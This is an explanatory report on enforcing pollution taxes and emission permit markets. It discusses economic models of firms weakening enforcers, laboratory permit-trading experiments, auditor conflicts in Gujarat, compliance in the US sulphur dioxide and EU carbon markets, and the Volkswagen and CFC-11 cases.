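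The size of this effect is unclear. Levi, Audrey Sacks and Tom Tyler found evidence in African survey data that trustworthy government can increase willingness to pay taxes, but they had no measure of what people actually paid. Levi also thinks it would be overwhelmingly difficult to vary her three conditions experimentally, but her historical work found that groups in one country responded differently to the same demand. In the world wars, English-speaking Canadians volunteered for the army in large numbers, while French-speaking Canadians, who thought the federal government had broken its promises about their language, resisted.

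### The threat of withdrawal

A firm can lower s without bribing anyone if the government needs its services. In Tilly's account, the bargains that rulers struck over protection made them vulnerable to courts, assemblies and "withdrawals of credit, services, and expertise". A simple model shows how a threat to withdraw services could stop a tax. The model and its numbers were invented for this report as an illustration.

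Suppose that a company supplies the computer systems a tax office runs on, and that the company owes a pollution tax. Let B be the benefit to the state of enforcing the tax against the company, including the revenue and the harm avoided. Let K be the administrative cost of doing so, q the chance that the company responds by withdrawing its services, and W the state's loss if it does. The state enforces the tax only if

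B > K + q·W.

Even without any threat, some evasion goes unpunished because of K. Doran (2013) argues that, because enforcement is costly, the best possible tax administration would almost certainly tolerate an appreciable amount of non-compliance.

Suppose B is $10 million, K is $1 million and W is $40 million. Enforcement is then worthwhile only if q is below 0.225. If officials think there is a one in four chance that the company will withdraw, they do better not to collect the tax, and s is zero for that company however large the fine. They would still collect the same tax from an ordinary manufacturer, because B exceeds K and the manufacturer has nothing to withdraw.

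A second supplier would change the result if it could take over quickly enough to cut W to $5 million. The state's expected cost of enforcement would then be at most $6 million, even if the company were certain to withdraw, so enforcing the tax would cost less than giving up at any q. With q at 0.5, the second supplier would be worth up to $6.5 million a year to the state, the difference between the cost of enforcing the tax and the cost of giving up. The second supplier has to be independent, because if it owed the same tax and withdrew at the same time, W would be $40 million again.

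The company also has to be willing to carry out its threat, which is credible only if the tax bill exceeds what the company would lose by withdrawing. It would lose the government contract and perhaps other customers, and it would gain only if withdrawing stopped the collection. If a year's tax is $8 million and withdrawing would cost the company $15 million, officials can ignore the threat. If withdrawing would cost it $3 million, they should take the threat seriously.

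A company deciding whether to retaliate against a tax may have more at stake than one government's bill for one year. If five governments are considering the same $8 million tax, the company might sacrifice a $15 million contract with one of them to discourage the other four. It could also delay repairs or assign its best engineers elsewhere, which would cost it less than leaving and would be harder to prove. It may never need to say anything, because officials might guess at q and decide not to send the bill, which would look like ordinary leniency.

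The state can deter or prevent withdrawal, for example by cancelling the company's other contracts or compelling it to continue the service. This works only if the state can do those things without the company's help. A government that relies on the company for its payroll might manage it, but one that relies on the company for its courts and police would find it much harder, because it would need those courts and police to carry out the order.

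Tilly's history also suggests that such vulnerability is not always a defect. Rulers who needed their subjects' money and cooperation had to concede rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal. Taxpayers who can withhold something from the state can demand a say in how it taxes them. The difficulty arises when one firm can withhold something essential and use that power to win an exemption from a law that still binds everyone else.

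### A state that lives on the tax

A government can also depend on the firms it regulates for revenue. A pollution tax raises money only while someone pollutes, so a government that relies on the tax has a reason to keep polluters in business. Economists sometimes call this fiscal dependence. Olson's stationary bandit model provides the theory, although Olson was writing about rulers who tax everything their subjects produce, not about pollution.

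The factory emits 100 − t tonnes if it pays a tax of $t per tonne, so the revenue is t × (100 − t). A tax of $60 raises $2,400. A tax of $50 raises the most, $2,500, when the factory emits 50 tonnes. If each tonne does $60 of harm, a ruler who cares only about revenue sets the tax $10 too low. If each tonne does $120 of harm, that is more than it would cost to prevent, so the factory should stop emitting. The ruler would still charge $50, because a tax that stopped the pollution would raise nothing. If the harm were only $30 a tonne, the same ruler would set the tax $20 too high.

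Olson argues that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in the territory. A ruler who takes a third of all income in taxes loses a third of any income that people lose, so he has some reason to prevent such losses. Suppose the $120 of harm is lost income, and this ruler also loses a third of whatever the factory spends on abatement and the pollution tax. His best pollution tax is then about $64, and the factory emits 36 tonnes, which is below 50 but well above zero. A ruler would choose zero emissions only if he counted at least $100 of the $120 as his own loss.

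Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) questions whether rulers behave like profit-maximising owners, and mentions Stalin and Mao. This popular objection to Olson also applies here, since an elected government is even less likely to set a tax purely for revenue. But fiscal dependence requires only that officials would struggle to replace the revenue, which seems plausible for any government that has already committed it to pensions or hospitals.

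Fiscal dependence affects enforcement in two opposite ways. A treasury that needs the $2,400 has good reason to measure the factory's emissions and chase unpaid bills, which raises π and s, but little reason to set a rate that would force the factory to close. If the polluter can leave, W also includes the lost revenue. In the example above, suppose the company also pays $20 million a year in other taxes and would move that income abroad. W then rises from $40 million to $60 million, and the state enforces only if q is below 0.15.

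### Why firms might want enforcement anyway

A firm may not always want a weaker enforcer, although the models above assume that it does. It needs courts and police to protect its buildings, collect its debts and hold its suppliers to their contracts, and these are often the same courts and police that would enforce a tax against it. A firm that corrupts a judge to escape a fine cannot rely on that judge when a richer rival sues it. Olson links the security of property and contract rights to the conditions for lasting democracy, and a firm that wants those rights to be secure might not want to undermine those conditions.

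This objection seems right when enforcement is hard to divide, because the same judges and marshals handle every kind of case and a firm cannot weaken them in tax cases alone. It also implies that few firms would want the state to collapse. But a firm can want strong courts and still want an exemption from one tax. Tilly's magnates had both government-backed force and tax exemptions. A firm's tax bill is usually a tiny part of the state's budget, so the courts will work about as well if it doesn't pay. The objection is also weaker for a firm that can protect its property without the state, for example by keeping it abroad.

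The objection is strongest for a firm so large that the courts would be noticeably short of money if it didn't pay. Such a firm has something like Olson's encompassing interest, but it might still prefer to fund the commercial courts directly and leave the pollution inspectorate without funds.

Permit markets seem to offer another defence. Permits have value only if the authority punishes firms that pollute without them, so permit holders should want enforcement. If weak enforcement cut the price from $60 to $30, someone who had bought ten permits to resell would lose $300. So would a firm that had already installed expensive equipment and planned to sell ten spare permits.

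But a firm that can still change its plans may gain from lax enforcement. In the two-factory market, the permit price fell from $60 to $30 when inspectors became lax with the original factory. Under full enforcement, the neighbour spent $1,800 on abatement and earned $600 from selling ten permits, for a net cost of $1,200. At the lower price, it spends $450 on abatement and buys 20 permits for $600, for a total of $1,050. Although it complies fully in both cases and sold permits under full enforcement, it is $150 better off when its neighbour cheats. Permit holders reliably defend enforcement only if they hold more permits than they will need or have made investments they cannot undo.

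A firm may also want the authority to police its competitors. Under a $60 tax, a factory facing an effective price of $30 saves $1,650 a year, which gives it an advantage over a rival that sells the same product and pays the full tax. The rival has more reason to complain than it would in a permit market, where the factory's evasion would make permits cheaper. The rival may also know the industry well enough to spot a false return.

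Complaints of this kind mainly raise π. A rival can tell the authorities that a competitor is cheating, but it cannot seize the competitor's bank account, and its evidence will not help much if officials already know about the evasion and are afraid to act. Rivals may also prefer that nobody is taxed, since two suppliers that each owe $8 million are both better off when the state taxes neither than when it taxes both. A supplier has reason to demand enforcement when its rival has an exemption it cannot get, but much less reason when the two can lobby or threaten withdrawal together.

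### Who watches the enforcer

If a firm's interests don't guarantee enforcement, someone else has to make sure officials do their jobs. Hurwicz took the title of his lecture from the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who will guard the guards. If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends and enforcement seems impossible. Hurwicz thought this conclusion was too pessimistic because many societies enforce most of their rules, though he called his evidence "casual empiricism".

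Hurwicz suggests several ways to end the chain. Some officials, whom he calls intervenors, have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power or respect to restrain their subordinates, but he thinks they may be rare. Where there are none, voters can give supervisors a selfish reason to act by removing those who tolerate corrupt inspectors. Ambition can also motivate officials who are not elected. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials arranged a sting. The arrests advanced the judicial officials' careers.

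A finite group of guards can also watch one another. If guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2 and guard 1 watches guard 3, each one is watched and no further guard is needed. For a pollution tax, the guards might be a tax office, a court and an auditor.

These remedies address officials who could do their jobs but choose not to, and are less useful when the office depends on the firm it taxes. An honest official whose office cannot function without that firm faces the same calculation as a corrupt one, because W is also a loss to the public. Voters can dismiss the official, but the replacement will depend on the same supplier. A circle of guards offers little protection if they all rely on one company to monitor one another, because a single failure would stop all the monitoring.

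Enforcement also depends on expectations. In *Fundamental theory of institutions*, Myerson (2009) reviews Hurwicz's theory and suggests an alternative that allows for focal points, which are outcomes people settle on because each expects the others to. Officials might carry out a seizure because they expect the courts and their colleagues to support them. If they came to believe that a firm could not be punished, they might stop trying, and the belief would prove correct even if the firm had done nothing to cause it.

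### Bans, standards and liability

A ban, an emission limit or a damages award, like a pollution tax, has little effect on a firm that nobody can punish. Hurwicz gives American Prohibition as an example of a ban that was never effectively enforced.

The table shows how the factory responds to different instruments when π is 0.7 and s is either 1 or 0.5. The fine is $100 for each unreported, uncovered or illegal tonne. Under liability, the neighbours recover $60 for the harm each tonne does, but only if they can prove their case and collect.

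| Instrument | Tonnes emitted if s = 1 | Tonnes emitted if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of $60 a tonne | 40 | 65 |
| 40 permits | 40 | 65 |
| Limit of 40 tonnes | 40 | 65 |
| Complete ban | 30 | 65 |
| Liability for harm | 58 | 79 |

When s is 0.5, the tax, the permits, the limit and the ban all lead to the same emissions, because the factory stops cutting when the next tonne would cost more to cut than the expected $35 fine. Liability does worse in both columns because damages only match the harm and don't make up for the cases that fail. If s were zero, the factory would emit 100 tonnes under all five policies.

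Some instruments can be easier to police than others. An inspector can see that a plant is breaking a complete ban if any smoke comes out of the chimney, but needs a meter to tell whether it has emitted 40 tonnes or 65. Hurwicz also mentions physical devices that punish without a guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. A regulator might require a boiler that cannot burn more than a set amount of coal, though someone would still have to make sure that the firm installed it and did not tamper with it.

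The factory has more to gain from disabling the enforcer under a tax than under a limit. Complying with the tax costs it $4,200, made up of $1,800 for abatement and $2,400 paid to the government, while complying with a limit of 40 tonnes costs only the $1,800. But the government also loses $2,400 a year if it fails to collect the tax. Under a limit, it loses no regular revenue when inspections stop, so a government short of money has less reason to resume them.

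## Laboratory and field experiments on enforcement

Because there is so little cheating to study in established permit programmes, economists have tested these models by paying students to trade in small laboratory markets. In a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed the incentives of the auditors who measure pollution at factories.

### A permit market with eight students

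Murphy and Stranlund (2004), in *Direct and Market Effects of Enforcing Emissions Trading Programs*, recruited 153 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst for 27 markets of eight people each. Some students traded in more than one market. Sessions lasted about two hours, and students earned about $14 on average, plus $7 for turning up.

Students earned experimental dollars by producing units of a fictitious good, and they needed a permit for each unit. The experimenters did not mention pollution in the instructions. Half of the students in each market earned $17 for the first unit, $16 for the second, and so on down to $1 for the seventeenth. The other half earned $16 for the first, $14 for the second, and so on down to $2 for the eighth. These earnings stand in for abatement costs, since a firm that emits one more tonne saves the cost of abating it. Without the permit rule, the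 students in each market could have produced 100 units in total. The experimenters issued 28 permits in some markets and 56 in others.

In each of twelve five-minute rounds, students produced goods and traded permits at the same time, and they could produce more than their permits covered. The computer then audited each student with a known probability and fined anyone it caught an amount that grew with each uncovered unit. In two of the three enforcement regimes, the expected fine was about $5 for the first uncovered unit and about a dollar more for each further one. One of the two had a 70 percent chance of an audit, and the other had a 35 percent chance with fines twice as large. The third and weakest regime also had a 35 percent chance of an audit, but its expected fine started at about $2.

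A student who cared only about average earnings would compare the expected fine on each unit without a permit with the permit price. At a price of $8 in either of the stricter regimes, that student would leave three units uncovered, because the expected fine on a fourth would be about $8.20.

*Imperfect Enforcement of Emissions Trading and Industry Welfare* (Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon, 2008) later added up the violations in each market. The table gives the results for markets where students started with roughly equal numbers of permits.

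| Permits issued | Chance of audit | Expected fine on first uncovered unit | Average permit price | Uncovered units, predicted | Uncovered units, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 70% | about $5 | $9.61 | 24 | 20.4 |
| 28 | 35% | about $5 | $13.26 | 24 | 12.4 |
| 28 | 35% | about $2 | $8.11 | 36 | 27.7 |
| 56 | 70% | about $5 | $7.09 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 56 | 35% | about $5 | $6.74 | 8 | 8.9 |
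| 56 | 35% | about $2 | $3.97 | 20 | 20.3 |

With 28 permits and the weakest enforcement, students produced about 56 units, twice the cap. When cheating was most profitable, the model predicted that every student would produce some units not covered by permits, but students complied fully in 27 percent of the observations. Sigman noticed something similar among real firms.

### How stronger enforcement partly offsets itself

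When an authority tightens enforcement in a permit market, firms that have been cheating try to buy permits to cover more of their emissions. Because the number of permits is fixed, the price rises, and a firm then saves more money by going without a permit it needs. Violations still fall, but by less than they would have at the old price.

Murphy and Stranlund measured both effects. Moving from the weakest regime to either of the stricter ones raised the permit price by $2.56. If the price had not changed, the tighter enforcement would have reduced the average student's violation by 1.69 units. The higher price increased it by 0.31 units, for a net reduction of 1.38.

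The price effect therefore cancelled 18 percent of the direct effect, whereas the model had predicted 58 percent. The model's prediction of the net reduction, 1.50 units, was close only because students responded much less than predicted to both the fines and the permit price, and these two errors nearly offset each other.

The offset was larger for the decision whether to cheat at all. In markets with 56 equally divided permits, students with high earnings from production had an estimated 99 percent chance of committing a violation under the weakest enforcement. Tighter enforcement would have lowered that chance to 48 percent if the permit price had stayed the same, but because the price rose, the chance fell only to 69 percent. Across the six combinations of student type and permit allocation that Murphy and Stranlund examined, the price increase cancelled an average of 43 percent of the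 direct effect of tighter enforcement.

Enforcement affected production, which represented emissions, only through the permit price. The $2.56 increase in that price led each student to produce about 1.3 fewer units, and audits and fines had no detectable separate effect. This agrees with Malik's prediction that a cheating firm emits as much as an honest one at any given permit price. It means that inspecting one small firm more closely in a large market will improve that firm's compliance but will not reduce total emissions. Targeting a large group of firms may raise the price enough to make the others cheat more.

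A tax has a fixed price, so this offset cannot arise. Murphy and Stranlund did not test a tax. But if students responded to a tax as they did to the permit price, closer inspection would lead them to report more of their emissions without producing less, as Harford predicted for firms that report some of their emissions.

Comparing the two stricter regimes also tests Becker's idea that an agency can replace inspections with larger fines. Across all the markets, Murphy and Stranlund found no statistically significant difference between the two regimes. With 28 permits, however, students left 20.4 units uncovered when audits were frequent and 12.4 when audits were rare and fines large. The students may have disliked the risk of a large fine, but the difference did not appear with 56 permits. Each row of the table covers only three groups of students, too few to show that inspections and fines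 are interchangeable.

### What lax enforcement cost the industry

When firms cheat, a permit market might also fail to leave pollution with the firms that would find it most expensive to cut. Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon tested this by comparing the groups above with six groups that could not produce more than their permits allowed. They found little waste. Before fines, students earned at least 96 percent of the most they could have earned given their group's total production. After expected fines, groups that could cheat earned between 87 and 98 percent of what the model predicted. The shortfall was largest with 28 permits, where students passed up profitable violations.

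These percentages compare each group with the best it could have done under the same enforcement. But lax enforcement made the industry as a whole better off, especially when the cap was tight. With 28 permits, groups that could not cheat earned about 417 experimental dollars a round, while groups under the weakest enforcement earned about 598 after expected fines. With 56 permits, the figures were about 707 and 752.

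Production in the experiment harmed nobody, so the students' earnings don't reflect the harm that real pollution does to other people. With 28 permits, weak enforcement led to about 28 extra units and raised earnings before fines by about $276, or about $10 per extra unit. Society would therefore be worse off if each extra unit did more than $10 of harm. Under full compliance, a cap of 28 produces a permit price of $12 to $13. If a government chose that cap so that the permit price matched the harm per unit, the harm would exceed $10 a unit, and weak enforcement would make society worse off even though the industry gained.

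When enforcement was weak in these markets, the students as a group gained more from extra production than some of them lost on their permits. They had no way to lobby for fewer audits, but as a group they would have had a reason to. Permit holders may therefore not defend the enforcer, even though weak enforcement makes their permits less valuable.

### Which firms to inspect

Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *A Laboratory Investigation of Compliance Behavior under Tradable Emissions Rights*, added a regime strict enough to make full compliance the profitable choice. Students faced a 70 percent chance of an audit and an expected fine of about $13 on the first unit not covered by a permit. Violations almost disappeared, averaging 0.4 units or fewer per student. With 28 permits, the average permit price was $12.57, within the predicted range.

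They also ran sessions in which students could not trade, so each student's initial permits became a fixed limit. Under the weakest enforcement and the tighter limits, students with high earnings from production exceeded their limit by 5.0 units on average, compared with 2.1 for the others. Across all the sessions without trading, the high-earning students' violations were about two units larger. When students could trade, the difference was close to zero. This supports Stranlund and Dhanda's argument that, in a permit market, an agency gains little by looking for firms with high abatement costs.

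The evidence is weaker on where extra enforcement reduces violations most. In one set of markets, moving from the weakest enforcement to the strictest cut violations by 3.1 units among students with high earnings and by 1.9 among the others. That difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment of this size could have missed a real difference. Students who had to buy permits also cheated more than those with permits to sell, which the theory does not predict.

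### An inspector who remembers

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *Emissions variability in tradable permit markets with imperfect enforcement and banking*, studied a regulator that treats past offenders more strictly. They ran 16 sessions, each with eight undergraduates at Purdue University, who earned about $26 on average. Every period, each student had to account for ten units by paying to abate them or by holding permits. Each market had 32 permits for the students' combined 80 units. After students chose how much to abate, a random shock changed the amount by up to two units. They could then trade again before reporting their emissions.

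Students began in a lenient group, with a 30 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 60 experimental dollars per unit. Anyone who paid a fine moved to a strict group, with a 50 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 150. Students in the strict group returned to the lenient one after an inspection found no violation.

The expected fine was 18 per unit in the lenient group and 75 in the strict one. Permits would have traded at 88 to 91 under full compliance, so a student who considered only the current period would cheat in both groups. But a student who complied in the strict group also had a chance of moving to the lenient one. With these inspection rates and fines, that chance was worth another 57 per unit, so complying in the strict group was more profitable than cheating at any permit price up to 132. The most profitable plan was to cheat in the lenient group and comply in the strict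 one.

Students did comply much more often in the strict group, though they did not follow the plan exactly. The economist Winston Harrington proposed this kind of scheme in 1988, and it may help explain why real firms obey rules backed by rare inspections and modest fines. The scheme depends on a reliable record of who has cheated, because a firm that could alter the record would face only the lenient fine each time.

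Higher permit prices made students less likely to comply, as Murphy and Stranlund had also found. Cason and Gangadharan kept inspection rates and fines the same in every session, so they could not measure whether stricter enforcement raises permit prices and thereby offsets some of its own effect on compliance. They found no sign that permit sellers complied more than buyers, which casts doubt on the Massachusetts finding that sellers did.

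In half of the sessions, students could bank unused permits for later periods. Banking kept prices steadier. When the shocks hit students independently, prices moved by about 6 dollars on average with banking and about 18 without it. But banking also increased cheating. Average emissions exceeded the cap in all eight sessions with banking and in four of the eight without it. With banking, a student who under-reported emissions could keep the spare permit and use or sell it later. The authors note, however, that students without banking could also have sold their permits and cheated.

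Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon (2011) describe truthful reporting of emissions as the main enforcement problem in markets with banking and imperfect monitoring. According to the theory they draw on, the penalty for a false report matters more than the fine for missing permits. Raising that fine does little to deter cheating, because a firm that underreports its emissions appears to have enough permits.

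### How far students resemble firms

In these experiments, students traded "coupons" or permits to produce, because economists worry that talk of pollution will affect some people more than others. Cason (2010), in *What Can Laboratory Experiments Teach Us About Emissions Permit Market Design?*, describes an experiment with Leigh Raymond that tested whether the wording matters. They told some students to imagine that they managed a power plant burning fossil fuels and could either buy permits or pay to reduce pollution. They expected this wording to make the students more honest, but it made them less honest. The wording affected honesty about as much as raising the chance of an audit from 25 to 50 percent.

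The amount of cheating in a student market is a poor guide to how much a real industry would cheat. The direction of the responses is more believable, since permit prices and penalties affected cheating as expected in both Massachusetts and Indiana. Cason recommends running more experiments with environmental managers, who can draw on their own experience.

The experiments are least realistic in how they collect fines. The computer recorded how many permits each student held, its audits revealed exactly what the student had produced, and it deducted any fine from the student's balance. The experimenters held the money until the end, so nobody could refuse to pay. In the earlier models' terms, the collection probability, s, was 1. Murphy and Stranlund gave students $10 of experimental cash each round to prevent bankruptcy. When one student went bankrupt anyway after three rounds, they dropped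 that student's data. Dropping the data was sensible for their purposes, but it removed the only participant who had become judgment-proof.

### Markets in which nobody can punish the seller

Cason also reviews two experiments on a market with a weaker enforcer. If a firm sells permits to a firm in another country and then fails to cut its emissions, the buyer's government usually can't punish the seller, and treaties seldom provide a way to do so. An alternative is to make the buyer liable by invalidating permits from a seller who defaults.

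In Cason's own experiment (2003), sellers could pay to improve their chances of meeting their targets. When buyers could not see whether a seller had done so, they paid less for the permits. When sellers could invite an inspection and show buyers the result, the market was more efficient. Godby and Shogren (2008) ran a market without such inspections, although sellers could build a reputation by trading repeatedly. Buyer liability performed badly there, with low prices, few trades and widespread market failure.

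Cason tentatively concludes that international markets need objective and credible certification of emission cuts. This would help buyers avoid bad permits, but somebody would still have to punish a buyer who ended up with too few valid ones. Buyer liability shifts the punishment from the seller to the buyer, which helps only if the authority can punish the buyer. The certifier must also be honest, and the sellers who invite an inspection may be paying for it.

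### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

Industrial plants in Gujarat chose and paid the private auditors who reported on their pollution, which gave the auditors a conflict of interest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a reform to the environmental audit market, designed to reduce this conflict and give auditors a reason to report accurately.

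Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. The reform made their reports more truthful and sharply reduced the share of plants they falsely passed as compliant. Duflo and colleagues also found that plants in the reformed system cut their emissions.

This experiment comes closest to testing a monitor that depends on the firm it monitors. Under a limit of 40 tonnes, the factory from the earlier examples would pay up to $1,800 a year, its cost of complying, for an auditor who reports 40 tonnes regardless of its actual emissions. It need not bribe or threaten anyone, because it can hire a different auditor next year, and auditors who want to keep their clients can infer what to report.

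If an auditor always reports 40 tonnes, audits have no chance of detecting a violation, however often they take place. To make detection possible, the regulator has to change auditors' incentives, for example by choosing them itself, paying them from a common fund, or sending a second team to repeat some of their measurements.

The plants cut their emissions, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports. If they had thought that nobody would collect fines, the reform might have made the reports accurate without reducing pollution.

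The reform also required an authority that could change the audit rules and make the plants accept them. Unlike the auditors, who depended on the plants for their fees, the state of Gujarat did not depend on any one plant to run its audits.

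## Enforcement in working pollution programmes

Since 1995, the United States has run a permit market for sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-fired power plants that causes acid rain. Its enforcement is close to what economists assume in their models. The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, has also achieved high compliance, although its regulators seem to have collected only a small part of the fines plants owed.

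### Sulphur dioxide in the United States

The American programme covered 3,520 generating units in 2006, and 1,062 coal-fired units produced most of the emissions. Each permit covers one ton.

Power companies have to fit their plants with monitors that measure emissions continuously. In *Policing carbon markets*, Calel, Dechezleprêtre and Venmans (2023) consider this requirement very effective. They reason that precise equipment makes it harder for a firm to pass off a false figure as an honest error and creates more of a paper trail. They also cite evidence that continuous monitoring reduced false reporting by Chinese power plants.

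Once a year, the EPA compares each plant's emissions with its permits. It freezes the accounts on 1 March of the following year, according to *Acid Rain and Related Programs*, its progress report for 2006. The EPA's *Acid Rain Program Annual Reconciliation Fact Sheet* states that, after checking the emissions data, the agency moves the permits each plant has used into a permanent retirement account.

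A plant with too few permits owes a penalty for every excess ton. Congress set the penalty at $2,000 in 1990 and tied it to inflation, so it reached $3,152 by 2006. The EPA (2025) put it at $5,053 for 2025 and $5,200 for 2026. The plant also has to surrender extra permits, so paying the penalty does not replace the need for permits.

The company must pay "without demand", meaning without waiting for a bill, and a formula sets the amount. An official who is reluctant to confront a powerful company therefore has no decision to put off unless the company refuses to pay.

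Suppose a permit cost $500 in 2006. A plant caught one ton short would have paid $3,152 and still had to give up a permit, for a total of $3,652. Buying the permit was cheaper if the plant expected at least a 14 percent chance of paying that total. The chance of detection was presumably far higher, since a monitor ran in the stack all year.

Every plant held enough permits to cover its sulphur dioxide emissions in 2006, and the EPA deducted no permits as penalties. The EPA's *Program Compliance and Market Activity* gives the same result for 2022, and the agency describes compliance as exceptionally high throughout the programme's history.

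Complying was fairly easy, however. In 2006, plants and traders held 15.7 million permits, including 6.1 million saved from earlier years, and plants emitted only 9.4 million tons. In a year when nobody owes a penalty, the EPA also doesn't have to show that it can collect one from a company that refuses to pay, although the compliance record suggests that power companies believed it could.

### What European regulators collected

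The European market covers carbon dioxide from more than 12,000 plants in 31 countries. The main rules are the same everywhere, but each country has its own regulator. In a working paper, Calel and colleagues used these national differences to compare ways of enforcing the same law. *Climate Policy* published a later version of the paper in 2025.

Each year, a plant writes an emissions report, gets an accredited auditor to approve it and sends it to the national regulator. It then surrenders one permit for each tonne of emissions. In most countries the plant chooses its auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat. All the regulators have the right to inspect plants themselves, but public disclosures suggest that several had not done so.

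The fine for each missing permit was €40 from 2005 to 2007 and €100 from 2008, rising with inflation from 2013. The plant also still owes any missing permits, which carry over to the next year.

By the end of 2020, plants had emitted 29.5 billion tonnes, about 95 percent of what the available permits and international credits allowed. In 2005, when national registries were still being set up, 22 percent of plants failed to surrender enough permits. After that, regulators recorded an average of 1.2 percent of plants as non-compliant each year, but Calel and colleagues applied the legal definition to the public data and found 4 percent. Most of the gap came from regulators' leniency in accepting late permits and letting plants count surplus permits from earlier years that the law treats as forfeited.

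The table shows what plants would have owed in fines by the end of 2020.

| Who counts as non-compliant | Average share of plants per year, excluding 2005 | Fines owed, excluding 2005 | Fines owed, including 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that regulators recorded | 1.2% | €13.0 billion | €34.0 billion |
| Plants that met the legal definition | 4% | €76.8 billion | €91.8 billion |

Calel and colleagues could verify only €2.1 billion in collected fines, which is 16 percent of the lowest estimate and about 2 percent of the highest. They warn that the true share may be larger, since some cases were still in court, some national reports were not public and some firms had gone bankrupt. They also asked the national regulators directly, but the verified total still fell short of the estimates.

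Anyone can compare a plant's reported emissions with the permits it surrendered, so the detection probability, π, was close to 1 for this kind of violation. But the collection probability, s, seems to have been low. In interviews, regulators said they were sometimes wary of fighting too many legal battles over fines and often preferred to help a plant back into compliance.

### Why plants complied anyway

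Economists call the combination of high compliance and rare punishment Harrington's paradox, after Winston Harrington, who proposed treating past offenders more strictly. Calel and colleagues found that the size of the fine and the chance of enforcement together explained only 12 percent of the variation in compliance.

They did find less non-compliance where enforcement was more likely, with a correlation of −0.81. Part of this correlation may come from how they handled missing information. They assumed that a country with full compliance and no enforcement actions would have punished every violation. This places the most compliant countries among the strictest, whether or not their regulators would have acted.

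The duty to surrender missing permits may explain some of the paradox. If a plant has to hand over the permit eventually, withholding it this year only postpones the cost. At a permit price of €25 and an interest rate of 5 percent, a year's delay saves the plant €1.25 a tonne. Even if regulators collected only 2.3 percent of the €100 fines, the expected fine would be €2.30 a tonne, more than the plant would save by delaying. This calculation does not hold if the plant expects the regulator to forgive the missing permit as well as the fine.

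Calel and colleagues found less support for other explanations of compliance. Sigman had suggested that firms might fear receiving fewer free permits in future, but in most countries, plants that broke the rules in the first phase fared about as well in the next allocation as those that complied. Some regulators publish the names of offenders, which should worry publicly listed companies more than private ones, but the listed companies did not respond more strongly. Investors can already look up a company's violations, so official announcements may add little.

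Calel and colleagues also tested for the effect that Duflo and colleagues had found in Gujarat. They expected plants under stricter monitoring to report fewer emissions figures just below their number of free permits. Giving regulators the power to appoint auditors made no statistically significant difference. Giving them the power to inspect plants did, but this was one of three tests, and Calel and colleagues caution against giving the result much weight. European governments also chose their own monitoring rules, so the study is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment on whether independent auditors work.

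False reports are harder to count than missing permits. Calel and colleagues checked European emissions reports against Benford's law, under which about 30 percent of the numbers in many sets of figures begin with a 1 and progressively fewer begin with each higher digit. Invented figures often don't fit this pattern. The European reports mostly fitted it, but those from plants short of permits fitted it less closely.

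After the fine rose to €100, the fit became slightly worse among plants that emitted less than 50,000 tonnes a year and better among larger ones. Small plants may use rougher measurements, which would give them more room to adjust a figure. The paper raises the possibility that some of them replaced open violations with hidden ones. The evidence is only suggestive, because permits also became scarcer in 2008 and the method cannot identify which plants lied.

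Most of the compliance record also comes from years when the market had spare permits. Calel and colleagues doubt that a cooperative approach will be enough as caps tighten and compliance becomes more expensive.

### Protecting the permits themselves

A permit market also needs someone to stop people stealing permits or using them for fraud. In 2010 and 2011, hackers broke into at least six European national registries and took more than 3 million permits worth nearly €50 million. Authorities shut the registries and suspended trading while they searched for the stolen permits.

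Tax fraud did much more damage. Criminals bought permits across a border without paying value-added tax, resold them with the tax added, and kept the tax. The French exchange BlueNext made the fraud easier by refunding the tax to buyers immediately. By one estimate, 90 percent of its trades between June 2008 and December 2009 were fraudulent. European taxpayers lost between €5 billion and €10 billion, several times the verified fines for excess emissions.

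Environmental regulators could not have dealt with this tax fraud alone. France exempted permits from the tax, and daily trading on BlueNext fell by more than 90 percent. Denmark's registry began asking account holders for identification and closed over 1,000 accounts. Police had made more than 100 arrests by December 2010, and courts later sent some offenders to prison for more than a decade.

### Volkswagen's test software

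The European figures show violations that officials could see but often did not punish. In the Volkswagen case, officials had the power to punish the violation, but their test did not reveal it.

American law limits the nitrogen oxides that a car may emit, and regulators checked compliance by running cars through a fixed routine in a laboratory. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise that routine. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted many times the legal limit.

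As with the old audits in Gujarat, more frequent checks would not have helped. Even with accurate laboratory equipment and honest inspectors, the results would have been wrong, because the company controlled how the car behaved during the test.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned the work. The researchers reported their results in 2014, but for more than a year Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults explained the discrepancy. It admitted using the software in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models for sale without a proper explanation.

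The researchers who measured the gas had no power to make Volkswagen explain it, recall a car or pay anyone. Regulators could withhold a certificate that Volkswagen needed, and American courts could punish the company. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017 and paid billions of dollars in penalties and settlements.

The United States was able to collect from Volkswagen partly because it did not depend on the company. Its courts and prosecutors could work without Volkswagen's software, so W, the state's loss if the company withdrew its services, was small. Volkswagen also had assets and customers in the country and wanted to keep selling cars there.

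### Illegal production of CFC-11

CFC-11, a chemical once common in insulating foam, destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments agreed under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, to end almost all production of it by 2010. In 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected, most likely because somebody was making it again.

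A second group traced a large part of the new emissions to eastern China, using air samples from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan and models of how the wind carries gases. This method could detect the gas even if factories hid their production from inspectors and left it out of official statistics.

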